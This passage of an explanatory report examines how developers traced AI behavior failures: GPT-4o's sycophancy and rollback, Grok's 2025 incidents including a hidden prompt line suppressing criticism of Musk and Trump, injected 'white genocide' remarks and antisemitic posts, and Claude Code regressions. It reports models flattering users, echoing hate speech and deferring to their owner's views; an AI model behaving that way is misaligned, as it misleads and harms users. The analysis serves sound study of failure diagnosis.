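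OpenAI had reason to doubt the March version, GG, when it restored it. Altman's post on X had blamed "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. They say OpenAI did not go further back because the March update had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. Engineers can often reverse one faulty change in ordinary software and keep the others, but restoring a model's old weights removes everything the model has learned since, along with the flattery.

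OpenAI told users that the restored version had "more balanced responses". This is compatible with the Times account if the March version flattered people less, but still too much. Let a be the rate of sycophantic answers in the withdrawn version, b the rate in the restored one and t the highest rate the developer considers acceptable. The rollback then removes this share of the excess:

(a − b) / (a − t).

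With invented rates of 60%, 45% and 20%, the share of the excess removed is 15/40, or 37.5%. Users would notice a clear improvement, and public complaints might die down, even though more than half of the excess would remain. OpenAI's assurance is difficult to evaluate without the real rates.

The March version's popularity did not show that it was sound either. *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025) noted at the time that it had reached second place on LM Arena. LM Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, so its rankings may partly reward flattery, as OpenAI's A/B test did.

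Outside checks after the rollback did not settle whether it had fixed ChatGPT's flattery. CNN (2025) reports that when one of its reporters asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it answered that there might be ways to explore the idea metaphorically but that no evidence supported it literally. Grok answered no to the same question. ChatGPT's answer was sane, if a little accommodating, but a single answer cannot establish how often a model flatters people. On May 8, Adler was still asking whether the chatbot was "actually fixed now". Answering that properly would require asking the March version, the April version and an older one the same questions, but after the rollback ordinary users could no longer choose the April version in ChatGPT.

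Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-4o worse at detecting mental health problems than its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI's release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's launch, and it concerned image generation, so the psychiatrists probably tested a version close to the one OpenAI had restored. Their result suggests that the restored model still had serious weaknesses, and GPT-4o has since become the subject of lawsuits. The psychiatrists did not test the withdrawn April version, however, so their result does not show how much the rollback helped.

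Restoring the weights may also leave traces of the bad version in people's accounts. The April update changed when ChatGPT saved memories about its users, and a memory saved that weekend could outlast the rollback. The restored model also uses the earlier messages when someone continues an old conversation. If the April version had told someone for two days that his theory was brilliant, the restored model would continue from a transcript full of that praise. OpenAI's postmortem does not discuss cleaning up saved memories or warning people about conversations from those days.

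### When removing a model is the failure

The April rollback restored a model that users already knew. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. The older models disappeared from an ordinary account as soon as it received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

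Less sycophancy was an improvement by the standard in OpenAI's Model Spec, but many users experienced the change as a loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression with a warmth that felt human. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was again available by default to all paying users. He conceded that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of its qualities, according to TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*.

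Restoring access to GPT-4o corrected a real failure, because users had built habits and creative projects around the model and OpenAI had removed it without giving them time to adjust. But the return may also have undone a repair. The demand for GPT-4o's warmth was the kind of user preference that had misled OpenAI in April, and it is weak evidence of whether the model was good for the people who missed it. Making GPT-4o an option for paying customers exposed far fewer people to it than keeping it as the default would have, but those who chose it probably included many who were especially attached to it.

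*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of how users reacted to two updates, the launch of GPT-5 and the removal of erotic roleplay from the AI companion app Replika in February 2023. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, comparing the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by sentiment and main emotion, and looked for explicit expressions of loss and mentions of mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums. Among the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 15% also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

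These figures show that posts on the forums became much more negative, but they do not measure how many users suffered. De Freitas cautions that the study analyzed the language of posts and did not assess users clinically, and that people who post on Reddit are likely to be heavier users than average. The share of negative posts can also rise because contented users post less or unhappy ones post repeatedly. GPT-5 also brought other changes that people disliked, including the loss of their choice of models, so we cannot attribute all 13 percentage points to its colder personality simply by comparing the two months.

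Another study analyzed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o, and found emotional attachment in about 27% of them, The Decoder reports. Some of these users had named the model or called it a friend. The study concluded that the forced switch, not attachment alone, was the main cause of the protest. If so, a developer could prevent some of the distress by announcing a change early and letting people use both models for a while. This is hard to do in an emergency rollback, when each extra day exposes people to the fault. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also found accounts of grief when companion chatbots ended through updates, safety interventions or shutdowns, and reports that no platform had deliberately designed such endings.

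OpenAI had more time when it finally retired GPT-4o. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025, and on January 29, 2026, the company announced that the model would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. It later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If half of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 opened it on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people.

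Even after GPT-4o's retirement, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that outside programmers could still reach it through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own replacements days before the retirement. Anyone who builds a replacement on the API writes its system prompt, so the prompt would include the line against flattery that OpenAI added in April 2025 only if the builder wanted it.

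## Finding the cause in prompts and code: Grok in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Google's advice to start with the most recent change is easiest to follow when the change is in a system prompt or ordinary code. Engineers can read both, compare them with earlier versions and edit them to see what happens. xAI blamed changed instructions for all three of Grok's public failures in 2025. Anthropic traced a spring 2026 decline in its programming tool, Claude Code, to a default setting, a caching bug and a line in the prompt.

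### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critical sources

In February 2025, people on X noticed that Grok 3 avoided naming Elon Musk when they asked who spread the most misinformation. VentureBeat reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the cause, a line in Grok's instructions that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was in the part of the prompt that governed web searches, according to The Decoder (2025).

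Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company removed it once users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). This was about as easy as a behavioral investigation gets, because the line prohibited exactly what users had found missing.

Outsiders could find the line because xAI did little to hide its prompts. Babuschkin wrote in a since-deleted post that users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. Willison preserves the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. According to The Decoder, Babuschkin described this as a precaution against Grok including the prompt in answers by accident.

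xAI did not explain how long the line had been active or whether removing it brought back the earlier answers. There is some evidence that it did not. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer after the removal. In tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning. A routine model update or different search results could have had the same effect, so the tests don't show that xAI was still protecting anyone. They do show that deleting an offending line may not return a chatbot to its earlier behavior, even when the line was clearly at fault.

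### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On May 14, 2025, Grok began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized campaign of killing. The Decoder reports that someone who asked about a picture of a dog received a long reply on the subject. When users objected that this was irrelevant, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again.

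The conversations had different users and subjects but shared Grok's standing instructions, which suggested looking there for the cause. Training can also give a model a fixation, but that would normally appear with a new version of the model. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and other issues, which also made a sudden change in its politics unlikely.

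xAI published an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to the statement that VentureBeat reproduces. xAI had by then reversed it, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports.

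The start time is unusually precise for a behavior failure, and the explanation fits what users saw. But xAI did not publish the added words. Grok gave its own version of the instructions, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence. Google considers reproducing a failure the best proof of its cause, and outsiders could not do that without the real wording to put back into the prompt.

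The missing wording might also help explain another reply. On May 15, Grok said it was skeptical of the historical figure of about six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI's statement did not mention this reply. The Decoder thought it might be a side effect of the unauthorized change, since Grok's version of the prompt called for skepticism toward mainstream narratives. In July, US lawmakers treated the Holocaust reply as part of the same incident and asked xAI what checks it had added since (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

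Fortune (2025) describes an update to Grok's prompt around that time that warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. If this line was active on May 15, an instruction that xAI had approved could also have contributed to the reply. Knowing the time of the reversal would help to separate the two explanations, but xAI gave only the start time. By May 21, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. If the approved line was still in the prompt by then, this is some evidence that it wasn't the sole cause, though a few good answers can't rule out an occasional bad one.

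### July 2025: antisemitic posts and outdated instructions

On July 4, Musk said that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the holiday weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

The antisemitic posts followed on Tuesday, July 8. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), PolitiFact's review of Grok's failures that year, describes one exchange. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism. When someone asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered Adolf Hitler. It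 also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

xAI published its explanation late on Friday. According to the statement as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. A code path is a series of steps that a program takes, and "upstream" here means before the request reaches the model. This software evidently helped to assemble the instructions that the model received. The update brought back deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

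The times are consistent with what outsiders saw. Czopek reports that Grok disowned its earlier posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern, which is 3 p.m. Pacific, sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific.

xAI said it had run ablations on these instructions and had identified three lines as responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces them:

- One line told Grok to tell it like it is and said it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
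- Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- A third told Grok to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the original post already contained.

xAI said these lines made Grok ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and made it reinforce leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company blamed the instruction about tone and context in particular for making Grok follow earlier posts instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

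Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the prompt history xAI had published since May. This doesn't contradict xAI, because a retired line might be older than the public record, and the company updated that record by hand. But anyone who had studied the published prompt on July 7 would not have known what instructions Grok was about to receive.

xAI also didn't explain why, if the "deprecated" lines were once in regular use, Grok had not praised Hitler then. Perhaps an older model handled them better, another instruction counteracted them, or the software gave Grok less of each thread. In any of these cases, the July failure would have resulted from combining the old lines with something new. In a related question published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, the lawmakers asked whether xAI's evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning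 signs. xAI's explanation of the cause did not describe any testing before the update.

### How ablation works

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small numerical example of prompt ablation. The prompt asks a model to calculate how long some workers will take to finish a puzzle. The researchers divide the prompt into three components: the puzzle's size and the workers' speed, an instruction to convert the units of the answer, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. With the complete prompt, the model answers 1 in all five attempts. The researchers then remove each component in turn, collect five more answers, and count how many differ from 1.

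Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speed changes one of the five answers. Removing the unit conversion instruction changes all five, four to 60 and one to 30. Removing the instruction to report a smaller number changes none. An investigator would conclude that the conversion instruction mattered most and the instruction to report a smaller number didn't matter.

The answer of 30 shows that this conclusion is too strong. According to the paper, the model was following the instruction to report a smaller number, and that instruction affected it only when the conversion instruction was absent. Five attempts are also far too few to detect a rare behavior, and a small A/B test has the same limitation.

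Lines that work together create a harder problem. Suppose a prompt contains two suspicious lines, A and B. They may be harmful only in combination, or either may be enough on its own:

| Lines left in the prompt | If A and B are harmful only together | If either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Failure | Failure |
| A only | No failure | Failure |
| B only | No failure | Failure |
| Neither | No failure | No failure |

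If lines A and B cause the failure only in combination, removing either one stops it. An engineer who removes A first may therefore declare it the root cause without testing B. If either line is enough to cause the failure, removing only one changes nothing, and the engineer may conclude that neither is responsible.

Testing every combination avoids these mistakes, but the number of replies needed grows quickly. Each line can be present or absent, so n lines give 2ⁿ combinations. Three lines give 8, and 12 lines give 4,096. At 1,000 replies per combination, a complete test of 12 lines would require about 4.1 million replies.

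A method that takes fewer trials is to remove each line from the full prompt and, separately, add each line to a clean one. For 12 lines, this takes 26 trials, including one each for the unchanged full and clean prompts. Removal finds lines that are harmful only together, and addition finds lines that are harmful alone. The method can still miss more complicated patterns. Suppose the instruction to match a post's tone is harmful if the prompt also contains either the line about offending people or the line about being engaging. Removing the tone instruction stops the failure, but removing just one of the other two lines does not, and no line causes the failure when added alone. The method would therefore identify only the tone instruction.

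xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" but did not publish the combinations it tried, the test posts it used or how often each version produced hateful replies. Its result is compatible with three lines that were each harmful alone and with three that were harmful only together. For the immediate repair this hardly mattered, because xAI could remove all of them. It matters to whoever writes the next prompt. If each line is harmful alone, xAI should avoid all three, but if they are harmful only together, it could safely keep two.

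### The published "politically incorrect" line

xAI's list of three did not include the new instruction in its published prompt about politically incorrect claims. Many observers suspected that line because it was public and the antisemitic posts came soon after it. The dates provide a rough ablation.

Grok had the published line by July 6, but the deprecated instructions arrived only late on July 7. Grok praised Hitler only after both were in place, so the published line was probably not enough on its own to produce that behavior. The line had other effects, however. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using xAI's prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but with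 the July 6 prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

xAI withdrew the published line after the antisemitic posts and restored it on July 15. If the line alone had caused the posts, they should have resumed. But xAI had also rewritten the surrounding software by then, and it had released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. The later period therefore differed from July 8 in too many ways to be a clean test.

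Running the model from July 8 with the deprecated lines but without the published one would test whether the published line helped cause the praise of Hitler. The line would be part of the cause if the praise disappeared, and a contributing factor if it only became rarer. Either result is plausible, since one of the deprecated lines also encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct. xAI could have run this test in an afternoon, and may have done so, but it did not publish a result.

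### Whether the cause was independent of the model

xAI said the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If the company meant that nobody had retrained the model that night, the claim is believable. The posts appeared within hours of a code change, and training is a slower way to alter a model's behavior.

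The Times experiment also supports the view that a prompt can change Grok's politics without retraining. By the July 11 version, the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers. Even with these instructions, Grok leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so they had not overridden everything it learned in training. The experiment tested opinions on policy, not whether a prompt could make Grok praise Hitler. If the reporters used only the prompts that xAI had published, they could not have included the line about offending people.

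The claim is much harder to defend if xAI meant that the model played no part in the failure, because an instruction has an effect only through the model's response to it. The three lines explain why Grok became more aggressive, but not why it praised a genocide. None of them mentions Jews, Hitler or surnames, and a human employee who received them would probably write blunt, informal replies without such praise.

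In the Steinberg exchange, the original post was cruel about dead children, and a chatbot that copied its tone might have been cruel in return. As Czopek describes it, though, the post did not contain the antisemitic idea about surnames. That idea must have come either from other people in the thread or from what Grok had learned or looked up. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. Engadget reports that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, which is hard to explain if Grok was only echoing other people's extremism.

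Musk also pointed to the model's general behavior, writing on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This fits xAI's account if the three lines made it that way, but suggests a deeper problem if Grok was already too eager to please.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, provide some evidence that it did. They collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok on X between March and October 2025 and used a classifier to find toxic replies. It flagged 366, or 0.09% of Grok's replies, and three people then read each one to see what had led to it. Most were merely obscene or insulting. They tended to come after a user asked Grok to play a character or used hostile language, which Grok copied. One insulting reply, about a Pentagon web page, dates from March, so Grok was sometimes abusive in this way months before the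 16 hours in July. xAI nevertheless called the July episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The March reply is not conclusive. xAI did not publish its prompts until May, and the instruction to reflect a post's tone may still have been in regular use in March. If it was, the reply would be further evidence against the instruction and little evidence about the model.

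The collection also contains little evidence about July 8 itself. The researchers sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, which would give about 400 for the whole incident. They also warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. Their classifier found no threats or identity attacks in seven months of data, although Grok's posts about Jewish surnames were plainly identity attacks. The researchers therefore treat 0.09% as a minimum.

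A direct test of xAI's claim would give the same instructions and threads to several models. Suppose that with the three lines in the prompt, Grok 3 produced hateful replies in 20% of threads and another company's model did so in 0.1%, and that neither did so without the lines. The lines would be the trigger in both models, but Grok would be 200 times as likely to produce a hateful reply when given them. An investigation that only removed lines from Grok's prompt could not reveal this difference, because it would use the same model in every trial.

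Even a perfect ablation shows only which words triggered the behavior, not why the model responded to them as it did. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows what system prompts do to the computation inside a model. The researchers compared models' internal activity with and without various prompts, and found that restrictive and permissive safety instructions altered it in almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.998 in models of commercial size. By this measure, an engineer would have trouble telling an instruction to be careful from one to be lax, even if the model's answers were very different.

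### Grok 4 and the limits of searching the prompt

Grok 4 soon misbehaved in ways that its prompt could not explain. Users noticed that it often searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its log showed a search for Musk's posts containing words such as "Gaza" and "Hamas", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The published system prompt did not mention Musk's views, and its instructions were to look for sources that represented all parties.

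An engineer who deleted lines from this prompt one by one would not have found the cause. Rewording the user's question revealed more. When asked "Who do you support", Grok searched for Musk's position, but when asked whom one should support, it consulted a range of sources and sometimes compared the arguments in a table. The word "you" seemed to trigger the search for Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own.

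xAI's explanation on July 15 was similar. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so it searched for what the company or Musk had said, Willison (2025) reports. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. It had already written in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it regarded the prompt change as a temporary remedy for a fault in the model.

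xAI explained another fault at the same time. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July 8 posts and could answer "MechaHitler". Removing the three deprecated lines could not have prevented this. The earlier failure had become part of the web, where a different model with different instructions found it. xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. It later appended the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

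These faults are a reason to look beyond the prompt. Within about a week of saying that the July 8 failure was independent of the language model, xAI promised to repair the language model to fix a different failure. The faults do not disprove xAI's account of July 8, since Grok 3 had written the antisemitic posts and Grok 4 was a new model.

### Claude Code: a default, a bug and a length limit

Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's models read, write and run software on a user's behalf. In early March 2026, users began to complain that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the complaints to three separate changes:

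| Change | Active | Models affected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate choice |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate choice with an unexpected effect |

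Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the program.

The software worked as Anthropic intended, so engineers had no defect to find. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting more visible when people complained, but most stayed with the default. The company later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it. The disagreement was about how much intelligence users would give up for speed. Anthropic's tests could measure both but couldn't show which one users preferred.

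The deletion of earlier reasoning was an ordinary bug. During a programming task, Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later use its reasons for editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of recently processed text, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, so when a user returned after more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again.

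Anthropic shortened that first request by deleting old reasoning. The program was supposed to do this once and then go back to sending the full history, but it kept deleting all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn until the session ended. Claude carried on with the task but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

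Human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product all failed to catch the mistake. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short test would not reproduce. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could test the version that customers had and still see nothing wrong. After finding the cause, they tested two of Anthropic's models on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

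The bug was active for 15 days, and the lower effort setting was also active for the first 12. Anthropic says the changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, which made the overall effect look like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, but a user with a long-running session would still have had a forgetful assistant until the company fixed the bug on April 10. An investigator who read that user's accurate report that the change had not helped could have wrongly concluded that the effort setting was harmless.

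Averages also hid the bug. Suppose that 10% of sessions resume after an hour's break, and that the bug raises the share of failed tasks in them from 10% to 20%. The overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 11%. Someone who takes long breaks sees twice as many failures, while a colleague who works without breaks sees no change and may think the complaints are imaginary. Dividing the sessions by idle time would reveal the problem immediately, but an engineer would first need to suspect that idle time mattered.

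For about six days between these two changes and the length limit, none of the three was active. Anthropic introduced the limit on April 16, the same day it launched Opus 4.7, so users could easily have blamed the new model for any decline. Because the limit also applied to older models, the two effects could be separated by checking whether Opus 4.6 declined that day, which the new model could not have caused.

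Anthropic had added the limit because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command or opening a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline in its chosen evaluations. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limit had reduced the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

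A 3% difference could arise by chance. If a model passes 80% of the tasks in an evaluation, engineers comparing two versions with independent runs need about 1,400 tasks per version for a three-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Running many evaluations also raises the chance that at least one will show a drop by luck. Anthropic does not say how many tasks or evaluations it ran, or whether 3% means three percentage points. But scores on the same evaluation fell by the same amount for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also didn't need to be certain, because removing the line was easy and a mistake would have meant some longer answers.

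Anthropic's ablation is more informative than the one xAI described because it connects a particular line of the prompt to a measured loss. But Anthropic says the length limit harmed coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes" and does not identify those changes. If the limit was harmless by itself, another line was also part of the cause and may remain in the prompt.

Anthropic also had better evidence than xAI that the fault was outside the model. It reports that the API, which provides the same models without Claude Code's prompt and settings, was unaffected. The effect of the limit on words between tool calls still depended on how the models work. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the text the company was trying to shorten may have been part of how the model solved them.

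## Finding the cause in training: GPT-4o's reward signals and the "goblin" metaphors

xAI and Anthropic could test a suspicious line in a prompt by deleting it. A suspicious change in training is harder to test, because the developer has to train the model again without it. OpenAI has published two investigations that traced odd behavior to training. The first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy on May 2, 2025, four days after the rollback began. The second, on April 29, 2026, explained why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, about five months after its researchers first measured the habit.

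### OpenAI's explanation of the flattery

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI says they included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the new signal probably also made the model more flattering.

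OpenAI presented this explanation as tentative, which was appropriate for a document written within days. It called the explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. A direct test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure sycophancy in each version, but the postmortem reports no such test.

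If OpenAI kept the versions of GPT-4o it had used to test each change separately, it could have run a new sycophancy evaluation on all of them without retraining. The original tests found each change beneficial, but they probably did not measure sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation also omits what its primary signal measured and how much weight it lost. A reward for user approval could plausibly compete with that signal, but it is less clear how fresher data could. The newer data may have included more flattering example answers, or it may have had nothing to do with the problem.

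In its shorter first statement, OpenAI said it already learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but in the postmortem it described the reward signal based on them as an addition. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way. If so, the restored March version had also learned from user approval, which might help explain why people were complaining about flattery before the April update.

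### How two harmless changes can cause flattery together

A small calculation shows how changes can pass their tests one at a time and fail in combination. Suppose that the reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w) × primary + w × user feedback,

where w is the weight on user feedback. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer therefore earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The two are equal when w is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, and above that the flattering answer wins.

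Now suppose that w starts at zero and that two separate changes each add 0.2 to it:

| Changes included | w | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Each change is harmless alone because the honest answer still gets the higher reward, but with both changes, the flattering answer does. As with prompt lines that fail only in combination, removing either change would stop the reward from favoring flattery. But testing another prompt requires only some more replies, whereas testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI names would require eight versions of the model.

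The table makes the shift look more sudden than it would be. Training changes how probable each answer is, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much in an idealized case. Reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With only two possible answers, the odds of flattery are multiplied by

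e^(β × (reward for flattery − reward for honesty)).

If a model flatters 20% of the time before this stage and β is 10, training with neither change reduces flattery to about 3%. With one change the model flatters 12% of the time, and with both, 36%. The first change looked safe in the table because the honest answer still earned more, but it nearly quadrupled the flattery left after training. A developer who measures sycophancy after each change therefore has a fair chance of noticing the problem before the combination makes it obvious.

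Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and then score new ones, favor agreement. For each question, they collected 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistaken belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favored agreement and rarer on the others.

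This supports OpenAI's explanation in general, but it can't confirm what happened to GPT-4o, because nobody outside the company can examine that model's reward signals. Shapira and colleagues describe most earlier evidence that preference training increases sycophancy as observational. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is also observational, since it describes what the company changed and what happened next.

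They also conjecture that people may reward agreement partly because they share the mistaken belief in the question, which should happen most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who asked the questions. A company that hired strangers to judge the same answers might therefore get a less flattering model. The researchers did not test this.

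### Whether preference training is to blame

Even if the new reward signal caused the jump in April, most of GPT-4o's sycophancy may have come from elsewhere in its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers have published the intermediate versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. These models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, which teaches them what people prefer. Across three benchmarks, their sycophancy scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

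Blank, Ying and colleagues reached a different result with OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked factual multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, objected to its answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. On the most similar benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, OLMo 3 rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% with preference training.

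The tests differ enough to explain some of this. SycEval, the benchmark with the smaller change, uses four escalating challenges. OLMo 3 had already abandoned most of its correct answers under that pressure before preference training, so there was less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues used single, mostly milder objections such as "Are you sure?".

The two studies agree that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. But when Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with preference data built the way OLMo 3's developers built much of theirs, Tülu 3's sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the data.

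For GPT-4o, then, removing the thumbs-up signal could still leave a fairly sycophantic model, because earlier training stages might have taught it the habit. *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends checking the data for every stage. However, its evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and much of their fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had undergone preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appeared early could therefore have come from other companies' preference data.

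### The goblin investigation

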